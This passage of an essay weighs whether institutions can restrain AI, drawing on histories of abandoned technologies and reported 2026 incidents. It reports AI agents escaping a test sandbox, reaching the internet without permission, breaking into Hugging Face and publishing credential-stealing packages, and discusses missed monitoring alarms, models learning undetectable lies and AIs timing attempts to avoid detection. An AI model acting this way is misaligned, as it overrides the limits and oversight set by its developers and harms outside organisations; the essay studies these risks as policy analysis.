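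Heninger is more optimistic. Replying to writers who thought that stopping AI for long would take a worldwide police state, he points out that tight regulation of nuclear power in one country slowed research around the world, while life otherwise went on much as before. Even China's recent experimental reactors follow designs from before 1970. Innovation in most industries depends on a few cities with unusual concentrations of skill and money, and if regulation breaks up such a cluster, it usually doesn't reappear abroad. Copying an existing technology is much easier than inventing one, so Heninger thinks a government has a better chance of preventing an invention than of stopping its spread.

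In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists many technologies that people delayed or abandoned. Governments gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. The US, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped plans for radioactive dust weapons. Entrepreneurs in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Maas thinks many of these refusals would have surprised people at the time. But he says the conditions that helped people hold back these technologies are weak or missing in AI. Some of the abandoned technologies needed long, uncertain development with nothing to sell along the way, and others belonged to a single institution that could cancel them.

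In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), Calestous Juma examined conflicts over coffee, margarine, tractors, recorded music and other innovations. He thought people oppose a technology mainly when they fear losing something, especially if they expect a few to get the benefits while many bear the risks. On that view, AI would face strong opposition if its profits went to a handful of companies, but the opposition might not succeed. The Luddites also feared losing something, and they lost it despite their resistance.

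Even people who expect AI to seize power use this record. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite nuclear power as proof that people can halt a technology. They want a narrow ban on research into more advanced AI, which would leave today's chatbots in place and affect few people, since hardly anybody owns dozens of top AI chips. They use history to argue that people can prevent a dangerous AI from being built, rather than that institutions could restrain one.

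### Which cases leave a trace

We should be careful about estimating odds from any of these lists. Maas points out that people remember the dangerous weapons governments built but mostly forget the ones governments rejected. Historians may also decide that an abandoned technology would never have worked, and so miss that somebody chose to give it up. Both habits would make people underestimate how often restraint succeeds.

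Other biases make resistance look more successful than it was. AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming, asking around and searching for technologies that people resisted, which will turn up more successes than a random sample of dangerous technologies would. Some apparent successes were also secret failures. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons and then continued to develop them, but anyone counting treaties in 1980 would have recorded this as a case of restraint.

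The record can't give a success rate for resistance, but it does show that people sometimes give up technologies worth billions of dollars a year. Korzekwa has doubts about even that, because the gains from nuclear power or faster vaccines would have gone largely to the public. A utility, for example, doesn't get paid for the lung disease it prevents. If no company could have collected most of the gains, giving them up was less of a sacrifice than their total value suggests.

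### Visible sites, bottlenecks and cheap substitutes

Resistance seems to have worked best where opponents could see what they were opposing, where a few suppliers or approving bodies could block the technology, and where decision-makers could easily do without it. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each case fits this pattern.

| Technology | Easy to see? | Bottleneck? | Cheap to go without? | Result |
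|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Yes | Licences and a few reactor makers | Yes, with coal and gas available | Almost no new plants for decades |
| Modified crops in Europe | Mostly | Seed approvals | Yes, since imports continued | Very little planting |
| Supersonic flight over the US | Yes | A few aircraft makers | Yes, with ordinary jets | Banned from 1973 |
| Cloning and editing people | No | Specialist skills and clinics | Yes, for nearly everyone | Few known breaches |
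| Ottoman printing | Fairly | The ruler's permission | For the ruler, yes | Almost three centuries' delay |
| Textile machines | Yes | No | No | Resistance crushed |
| Threshing machines | Yes | No | Fairly, while labour was cheap | Slowed, at a terrible price |
| Encryption | No | No | Less and less | Controls mostly abandoned |

Every refusal that lasted required little sacrifice from the people who decided on it. Visibility by itself mattered less, since the Luddites could see the machines but failed to stop their spread, partly because soldiers guarded them. Eight chosen cases can't prove a rule, and knowing that a refusal lasted can make us underestimate the sacrifice it required.

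AI fits the first condition better than most software does. Training the largest models takes large data centres full of specialised chips. These buildings are hard to hide because each uses as much electricity as a town. *The axis of US decline*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, deplores opposition to data centres and mentions a letter in which some two hundred environmental groups demanded a halt to new ones in the US. As at Bodega Bay, people who object to a technology in general can fight a particular building near their homes. However, Korzekwa warns that a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine.

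Researchers disagree about whether AI has a bottleneck that governments could control. Heninger notes that only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work at several stages of making AI chips, so a few governments could control the supply. Kapoor and Narayanan see no AI equivalent of enriched uranium and point out that the methods are widely known. The two sides seem to have different risks in mind. Scarce chips limit who can train the most capable new model, but they do much less to limit who can run a model that anyone can download, since some of those already run on a single chip. Until its release, a large model therefore has some of the features that made reactors easy to control, but after that it is more like the code printed on T-shirts.

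Going without AI is likely to be expensive for the people who decide whether to do so. Companies can sell each new model while they work on the next, whereas the developers of a weapon might wait twenty years for one that works. *Faster, Please!* reports that Goldman Sachs expects Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to invest a combined $5.3 trillion from 2025 to 2030, which suggests the companies expect to keep much of the gain. But Heninger argued in 2023 that politicians can't tell the promises made for AI from the hype around other technologies. That argument is less persuasive now that AI systems do useful work every day.

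Governments also worry about losing ground to rivals. The Washington Examiner's *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday's nuclear power opposition* objects that the bills in Congress to pause new data centres would do nothing to stop AI in China. Italy could give up nuclear power and import electricity from its neighbours, but a country that gave up AI might not be willing to depend on a rival for it. Heninger's point that innovation rarely moves abroad is a weaker answer to this worry when a rival already has a strong industry of its own.

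### A technology that acts without being adopted

All these struggles were between people. A reactor couldn't lobby the regulator or rebuild itself in Mexico after opponents blocked it in California, and a threshing machine couldn't run unless somebody operated it. None of these technologies had aims of its own, so stopping people from building or using it solved the whole problem.

That is still true of an AI nobody has trained. The history of resistance is directly relevant here, because the opponents are companies and governments, which have lost such contests before. It is also relevant to people handing authority to AI, since a hospital can decline to buy an AI much as a European farmer can decline to plant modified maize. But declining to buy one does not protect the hospital from an AI that breaks into its network. Computer worms, epidemics and perhaps the Spanish conquests are better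 comparisons for that, since their victims had not chosen to adopt anything.

An AI could also influence regulation before it had any power of its own. Companies have long lobbied for technologies they profit from, and a misaligned system that advised them could improve their arguments or help them hide bad test results. Past cases don't show how well regulators would handle this, because none involved companies advised by such a system.

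Korzekwa also argues that partial resistance may help less with AI than with nuclear power. Stopping half of all nuclear plants prevents about half of the waste, but a single AI system might endanger the whole world. Suppose developers would otherwise build 100 dangerous systems, each with an independent 5% chance of causing a global catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If resistance prevented 90 of the systems, the chance would still be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Preventing that many would be an outstanding result by historical standards. US resistance to nuclear power was among the most successful in the record, yet the country still runs dozens of reactors.

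The pauses also tend to end. Most of the evidence Heninger found is for pauses of about fifty years, and he doesn't think we can infer much from it about a thousand-year pause. He argues that an institution can last that long only if it persuades each new generation that it is worth keeping. American resistance to nuclear power weakened when wealthy technology companies wanted more electricity, some of which will run AI.

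## How well institutions have checked AI so far

Institutions have had only four years to deal with AI since ChatGPT appeared, while Americans argued over nuclear power for decades. To restrain AI, institutions have to withhold authority from systems that haven't been shown to deserve it, catch and stop problems, and make rules before more capable systems arrive. So far they have been most careful in fields like medicine, where a mistake would hurt an identifiable patient, and least careful inside the companies that build AI.

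### What people have handed over

AI companies quickly handed most of their programming to AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. People still direct most of this work. At Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

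Programming is a sensible place to start using AI, because a team can test code and undo a bad change. But some of this code is used to build the next AI. The evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This fits the AI Futures Project's argument that AI laboratories are among the most important adopters of AI.

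Utah has been much more cautious about letting AI prescribe medicine. In October 2026 it began a pilot that lets an AI prescribe acne treatments from a short list without a doctor's visit. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

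Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this kind of gradual trust. It works well for acne cream, but 500 cases are too few to rule out rare errors. Even if the AI made no serious mistakes in 500 independent cases, its true error rate could be about 0.6%, since a system with that rate would have about a 5% chance of making none. A regulator might accept that rate for acne cream but not for a power grid.

When Anthropic tried to limit how the US military could use its models, the Defense Department punished it. The department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful use", but Anthropic refused to permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the department declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that Congress meant this label for covert sabotage, not openly stated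 limits. A federal appeals court upheld the department's decision over one judge's dissent, while a federal judge in California concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

Whatever the courts finally decide, Anthropic can keep only its own models out of such weapons, and one company's refusal does little if a competitor will agree to the same work. Anthropic accepted that the department could stop using its products and offered to help with the move to another supplier.

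### Noticing the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models for hacking ability when they escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, an OpenAI team saw an AI agent using an improvised message board and getting onto the internet without permission |
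| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm during a test, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal software service and shut the service down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
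| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected this activity with the intrusion, told Hugging Face and began containing it |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

Hugging Face, the victim, announced the attack three days before OpenAI noticed anything wrong. Bailey (2026) recounts in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement, and that many experts assumed a foreign government was responsible.

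OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents had reached the internet on 8 July. That is close to the 10-day median that Air and colleagues cite for companies detecting an intruder, but OpenAI should have detected the agents more easily because they were running on its own machines, in a test of their ability to hack.

The missed alarm in June is stronger evidence against the optimistic view of institutions than the slow detection in July. OpenAI's staff knew that agents were using the message board and moving through the company's network, and they could have withdrawn the company's cooperation by stopping the test, without losing much. Unlike the utility in the grid example, they didn't have to choose between a dangerous AI and a blackout in January. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not yet grasp the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

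OpenAI could fix some of this fairly easily. It says that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it wasn't using those safeguards in these tests. It has since promised to monitor its research systems more closely and make its response to incidents more centralised.

By early August, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in its own July tests, and began building real-time monitoring only afterwards. These disclosures suggest that companies and governments are willing to admit failures, but the number of incidents that nobody noticed is still unknown.

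### What the law required OpenAI to report

Bailey found that none of the state laws on advanced AI, in California, Illinois and New York, would have required a report of the break-in. California's law, passed in September 2025, requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026) and its companion recommendations for California explain why so few incidents qualify.

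| Kind of incident | When a California developer must report it |
|---|---|
| Theft of a model's weights | If it causes death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control of a model | If it causes death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm | If it involves 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| A model deceiving its developer to escape controls | If this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe |

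Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face incident, so the first three rows did not apply. The fourth depends on a judgement that a developer can't make with much confidence and has an obvious interest in making narrowly. If a foreign government stole the weights of a leading model, the developer might not have to tell California. Since the Hugging Face breach, a California executive order has directed officials to recommend a broader definition that would cover similar incidents.

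The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". But legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for finished AI products and didn't adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI thinks only harm to property could plausibly apply to the Hugging Face case, and that "property" in EU law probably means physical property, in which case OpenAI did not have to report the incident.

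The European Commission, which enforces these rules, reads them more broadly. Its guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and LawAI argues that this includes attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. But the guidelines don't bind companies or courts.

The duty to report also depends on which model was involved. The act clearly applies to models on the European market, but an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking. LawAI thinks the duty probably arose because a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. OpenAI had released Sol on 9 July, two days before the break-in. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI might not have had to report an equally serious attack under the act.

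OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, but not an earlier one, in May. In that incident, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. European regulators didn't learn of the RubyGems incident, partly because the law was unclear and OpenAI could choose how to read it.

### Restricted models, emergency fixes and company pauses

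Since April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have offered some of their most powerful models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to approved security partners (R&D World, 2026). About 50 organisations used Mythos to look for flaws in software and found more than 10,000 serious ones. Mozilla fixed 271 weaknesses in one version of its Firefox browser with the model's help. Restricting access gave defenders a head start. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this kind of benefit, even though they favour resilience over restriction.

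A company that keeps a model from the public can still run it internally. The prototype that broke into Hugging Face was more tightly restricted than Mythos, since no outsider could use it. Restricted release protects people from misuse by customers, but much less from a misaligned system inside the laboratory.

In October 2026, PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, turned out to have two critical flaws, which security researchers had found with the help of AI. PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

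The organisations didn't need a government order or a worldwide agreement to take these measures. Each had its own reasons to protect its site and lost little by briefly limiting access. The episode suggests that institutions can respond quickly to a danger they understand, at least when a fix is available. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a danger that has no fix, or one where the people who have to act would lose a great deal.

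AI companies have also paused some of their own work. On 20 July OpenAI said it had paused a model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the software site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

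Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It had also started training sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal. Smaller research projects continued, so the company will recover some of the lost time.

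Six weeks is a fairly long delay in AI, though it would be a short one in nuclear power. R&D World cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading laboratory's major releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. Anthropic was therefore giving up a little less than one release cycle. Amodei calls that substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that delayed for a year on its own would probably lose its lead, and with it much of its influence over how others build AI.

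Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the delay was announced, though they had fallen the week before and other news may have affected the price. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it gives some reason to doubt that the stock market will always force companies to hurry.

### Rules that depend on consent

President Trump's main order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a voluntary review. He had planned to sign a similar order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The version he signed on 2 June asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, down from an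 earlier figure of 90 days.

In August the leading companies agreed to a more detailed framework with the White House, which decided not to publish it. Nolan's sources said it covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that posed national security risks, but did not clearly define either term. It apparently left out open-weight models, which especially worried US officials because Chinese companies were releasing very capable ones. A 30-day review before release would also do little about risks during testing, when the Hugging Face break-in happened.

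Secrecy makes the framework harder to judge and enforce, because journalists and legislators can't say a company broke its promise if they don't know what it promised. Critics with differing views objected, including a group that wants stronger rules and a think-tank researcher who thought the framework would in effect become a licensing system.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check its controls, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee make sure that problems get fixed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties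 and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they should use.

These promises might still change behaviour. An auditor can embarrass a company, although a company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one. The text also does not rule out making the steps law.

By November, the heads of two leading companies wanted more than this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed five principles for federal law. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models and could block dangerous ones. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees, as bank examiners do in some banks. The other two principles would limit how fast AI can improve itself and stop companies from training or deploying models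 beyond certain capability levels without better safeguards.

The limit on self-improvement would require a company that had trained a much more powerful model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. If each new model takes *b* days to build and the wait is *w* days, the company can complete 365/(*b* + *w*) rounds a year. The table shows what would happen if AI cut the building time from 60 days to 10.

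| Waiting period | Rounds a year when building takes 60 days | Rounds a year when it takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 36.5 |
| 14 days | 4.9 | 15.2 |
| 90 days | 2.4 | 3.7 |

The building times are invented, but they show why a fixed wait matters more as AI speeds up research. The faster building time would give six times as many rounds a year without a wait, but only about one and a half times as many with a 90-day wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for research aimed at making its models more capable, which would limit the speedup much less than a 90-day wait. A company could also weaken the rule by making many small improvements, none of them large enough to trigger the wait.

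Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI can surpass people, with the limits rising as safety methods improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, and the first test would be whether people can monitor what the model is doing. They propose to measure capability mainly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist has acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently, according to UA.News. The proposal doesn't explain what the government would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

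Critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, that is, of helping to write rules that protect it from competitors. Sacks made this accusation in 2025, and it gained force in October 2026 after somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress. The economist Alex Tabarrok answers that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, while the argument over AI is public. Both could be partly right. A rule that slows every laboratory might make people safer and also protect the leading companies.

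### Voters and the new Congress

The public wants stricter AI rules than it has. Four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development, according to Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He also cites a finding that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in the November midterm elections said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice.

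WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) lists the campaign issues as lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, so these voters weren't necessarily thinking about an AI takeover. Congress could respond to all three issues without addressing the risk that a laboratory loses control of a model.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress and will take over in January 2027. They plan many bills on AI and data centres, after a Congress in which Republican leaders declined to pass restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Trump could veto any of these bills. Lau and colleagues count 56 Democratic senators and at least 259 Democratic representatives. Democrats need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster, but overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives,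 so they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. Trump will be president for the whole of the new Congress, until 2029.

Wiblin sees several ways around a veto. Congress could start with measures that both parties like, such as making companies protect their models' weights from theft. It could attach others to bills that a president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. It could also hold hearings and question company staff under oath, which needs no presidential signature. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that lawmakers were already trying to add three measures to this year's defence bill, including closer tracking of AI chips sold abroad and an 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China. These would restrict China's access to chips but wouldn't make American laboratories safer.

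Even sympathetic lawmakers may move slowly. Senate Democrats formed a working group on AI in 2023. Senator John Hickenlooper, who wants a new committee on the subject, admitted in November, "There’s a perception that we haven’t done anything", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a similar panel in the House because it would reduce their own authority. But Ted Cruz, a senior Republican, says in the same article that he hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk.

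California needed almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass a fairly light transparency law. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* asks why anyone should expect stricter rules within a year. They are more plausible partly because legislators in 2027 will be responding to several real incidents, rather than preparing for hypothetical ones as they were in 2025. Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face break-in and the public resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did more than anything else to build support in Congress, but he guesses that overcoming a veto would take another event at least as shocking.

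### Waking up, or waiting for permission

An optimist can point out that the break-in did limited damage and still prompted a large response. Within about four months, OpenAI published a detailed account of its failures, California began to revise its law, two leading companies slowed their work, and Amodei asked Congress to let the government halt dangerous development. Opponents of nuclear power took many years to achieve as much. If institutions learn this quickly from small accidents, they may be ready for larger ones.

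A pessimist would say the companies agreed to nearly everything that slowed them down. OpenAI and Anthropic decided when to pause and will decide when to resume. The federal review is voluntary, and the companies helped set its terms. The government did coerce Anthropic in March, but it did so to punish the company for limiting how its models could be used.

Some checks don't depend on the companies' consent. The European reporting duty is binding, whatever its exact scope, and in June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, accusing it of hiding ChatGPT's risks to minors. Such lawsuits can make companies more careful over several years, but they are too slow to stop an AI agent that needs three days to reach the internet and start breaking into another company.

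Voluntary restraint is also weaker than the companies would like. OpenAI says its September pause came at "a real competitive cost", and that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Amodei thinks only a law can make everyone comply. If these statements are sincere, competition is already making leading companies take risks they would rather avoid, and if they aren't, the companies' promises of restraint are even less reliable. Either way, the pessimist has the better account of 2026. The optimist's case depends on what governments do next, and when AP published *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* on 4 December 2026, it was still unclear how much oversight the companies would accept.

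### Institutions that depend on AI

AI may also weaken the institutions that are supposed to check it, as Boston University law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. They use "institutions" to mean the shared norms and habits that hold fields such as law, medicine and journalism together. They think AI damages these norms and habits in three ways, even when people use it as intended.

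People who pass skilled work to a machine get out of practice, so the institution loses expertise. Automating a decision removes the moments when somebody might have stopped to think or objected. People who consult a machine instead of a colleague have fewer chances to argue and build a common purpose. The professors argue that an institution that has lost all three can no longer adapt, and they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions".

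The evidence from 2026 falls well short of showing that human institutions can reliably keep AI in check. Hugging Face relied largely on AI to detect and analyse the July attack, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. At OpenAI, people were available to stop the June test but let it continue, so having a person in the process did not guarantee careful thought. Some public institutions are also losing expertise for ordinary political reasons. According to WilmerHale, the main US agency for protecting civilian networks has had its staff and budget cut.

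Hugging Face's experience shows how dependence on AI can limit an institution. Its staff first tried to examine an attack using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the models' safeguards blocked them because examining an attack looks much like carrying one out. They then turned to GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model they could run on their own machines. A regulator that got its AI tools from the companies it supervised could have similar trouble, and might not have a substitute ready.

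The loss of skill is harder to judge because it would take years to appear. The physicians who check Utah's AI learned to diagnose skin conditions without it, and the engineers who reconstructed the July break-in learned their trade before AI wrote most of the code. If Hartzog and Silbey are right about expertise, institutions in 2026 were relying on skills that the next generation of physicians and engineers may not have.

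## How much weight institutions deserve in an estimate of risk

The record of 2026 gives some reason to trust institutions and more reason to doubt them, but it doesn't show how much they should lower an estimate of catastrophic risk. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith splits the path to catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability, so readers can see where institutions affect the estimate and by how much. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying all six gives the chance of a catastrophe of this kind by 2070.

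| Premise | Probability | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can afford to build AI systems that make plans, understand what power over people would bring them, and beat the best humans at work that confers power | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
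| 4. Some systems in use seek power in this way and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith published these figures in 2021 and asked readers to treat them as tentative. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

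### What the fifth premise measures

Institutions matter most in the fifth premise. By that point AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and people either contain them or lose control for good. If we expected people to contain nine such disasters out of ten, we would set the premise at 10%, and the total risk would fall to 1.3%. If we expected them to fail four times out of five, the total would be 10.3%. Even if they always failed, it would be only 12.8%, because Carlsmith thinks the world probably won't reach that point.

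A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith cites an estimate that covid cost the United States alone $16 trillion, and Americans did not lose control of their future. But the AI systems in his argument, unlike a virus, would plan to stop people from recovering.

He expects people to get some practice on weaker systems first. A laboratory that notices an AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down, and worse incidents might lead to product recalls, new laws and treaties. But he argues that such warnings might not be enough. Developers could correct the behaviour they saw without correcting its cause. For example, penalising a model for lying might teach it to tell only the lies that nobody will detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what people will catch, so visible failures could become rarer even if the systems were no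 safer. And some developers may carry on after the cautious ones have understood the danger. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, but governments still haven't solved the problem.

Institutions also affect earlier premises. Carlsmith set the third at 40% partly because he expects regulation, lawsuits and public anger to make doubtful systems less attractive to use. He gave the fourth a 35% chance of being false partly because people may respond well to smaller failures. If better institutions halved the probabilities of the third, fourth and fifth premises, his overall estimate would fall to about 0.6%, an eighth of the original.

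We can easily count the same institutions twice. Suppose they are strong in half of all futures and weak in the other half. With strong institutions, a trillion-dollar failure has a 35% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 10% chance of growing into a permanent loss of power. With weak ones, the chances are 95% and 70%. The averages are 65% and 40%, which are Carlsmith's figures. But about 73% of the futures in which the failure happens have weak institutions, so the right figure for the fifth premise is 54%, and the total risk rises to 6.9%. We should therefore base the fifth premise on how well institutions would work after failing to prevent a disaster, not on how well they usually work.

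The first two premises look much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021. Companies are spending heavily on AI agents, and some of these agents can already do original security research and take over a hardened network. Setting both premises to 100% and leaving the others unchanged would raise Carlsmith's estimate to 9.9%, nearly double the original, without any change in his view of institutions.

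### Five barriers and a hundred attempts

Carlsmith's fifth premise combines many safeguards in one number. Sienicki and Sienicki instead list barriers that would have to fail before a disaster became permanent, including alignment, evaluation, containment, governance and intervention. If five independent barriers each stopped half of all attempts to cause a catastrophe, about 3% of attempts (0.5⁵) would get past all five.

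Many systems might try, though, or one system might try many times. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.5⁵)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 96%.

If the first failed attempt leads people to prevent all later ones, the chance stays at about 3%.

The barriers might also share a weakness. If there is a 20% chance that they have a weakness that makes all five fail, and they otherwise work independently, a single attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5⁵, or 22.5%. The last column below shows the effect of improving one barrier so that it stops 90% of attempts.

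| Situation | Each barrier stops half | One barrier stops 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, independent barriers | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| 100 independent attempts | 96% | 47% |
| 100 planned attempts, but people stop the rest after the first failure | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| One attempt, and all barriers fail together in one world in five | 22.5% | 20.5% |

A much stronger barrier greatly reduces the risk from a single attempt, but still leaves nearly a 50% chance of disaster over 100 attempts. It also helps little when the main danger is that all the barriers fail together. Halving the chance of such a shared failure, from 20% to 10%, would cut the risk from 22.5% to 12.8%, even if no barrier improved. The strength of any one barrier therefore matters less than how independent the barriers are, how many attempts there are, and whether people learn from failed attempts.

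People seldom learn everything or nothing from a failure. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and *s* the chance that a failed attempt leads people to stop all later ones. If the attempts would otherwise continue indefinitely, the chance that one eventually succeeds is

*p* / (*p* + *s* − *ps*).

With *p* at 3.1%, the result is about 6% if half of all failures lead to a full stop, and about 24% if one in ten does. OpenAI resumed testing quickly in July 2026, which shows that a failure doesn't always lead to a full stop, but the pauses later that year suggest that *s*, the share of failures that do, is above zero.

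The formula also assumes that people notice failed attempts. An AI that waited until it was likely to win would make fewer attempts and give people less to learn from. The 3% would then be far too low for an attempt made at that point.

Shared failures are plausible because institutions increasingly rely on the same few AI models. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that errors could become correlated when essential institutions share models or infrastructure. If a company used one model to write its code, test its new systems and monitor them, a flaw in that model could weaken three barriers at once. Political pressure could also weaken several barriers together. For example, a government that feared losing a war might relax testing, monitoring and export rules at the same time.

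On the other hand, attempts may be less independent than the example assumes, which would make people safer. If 100 copies of a model try the same attack and the first fails because a password has changed, the other 99 will fail too. The 96% figure is therefore too high for copies that use the same method, though not for many systems with different plans.

### Forecasters who trust correction more

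Good Judgment, a forecasting organisation, asked superforecasters to judge Carlsmith's premises. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of predicting events such as elections and wars. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports that they gave the first three premises higher probabilities than he had (80%, 90% and 58%) and the last three much lower ones. The table shows the results of multiplying these figures in stages.

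| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion-dollar failure happens | 14% | 10% |
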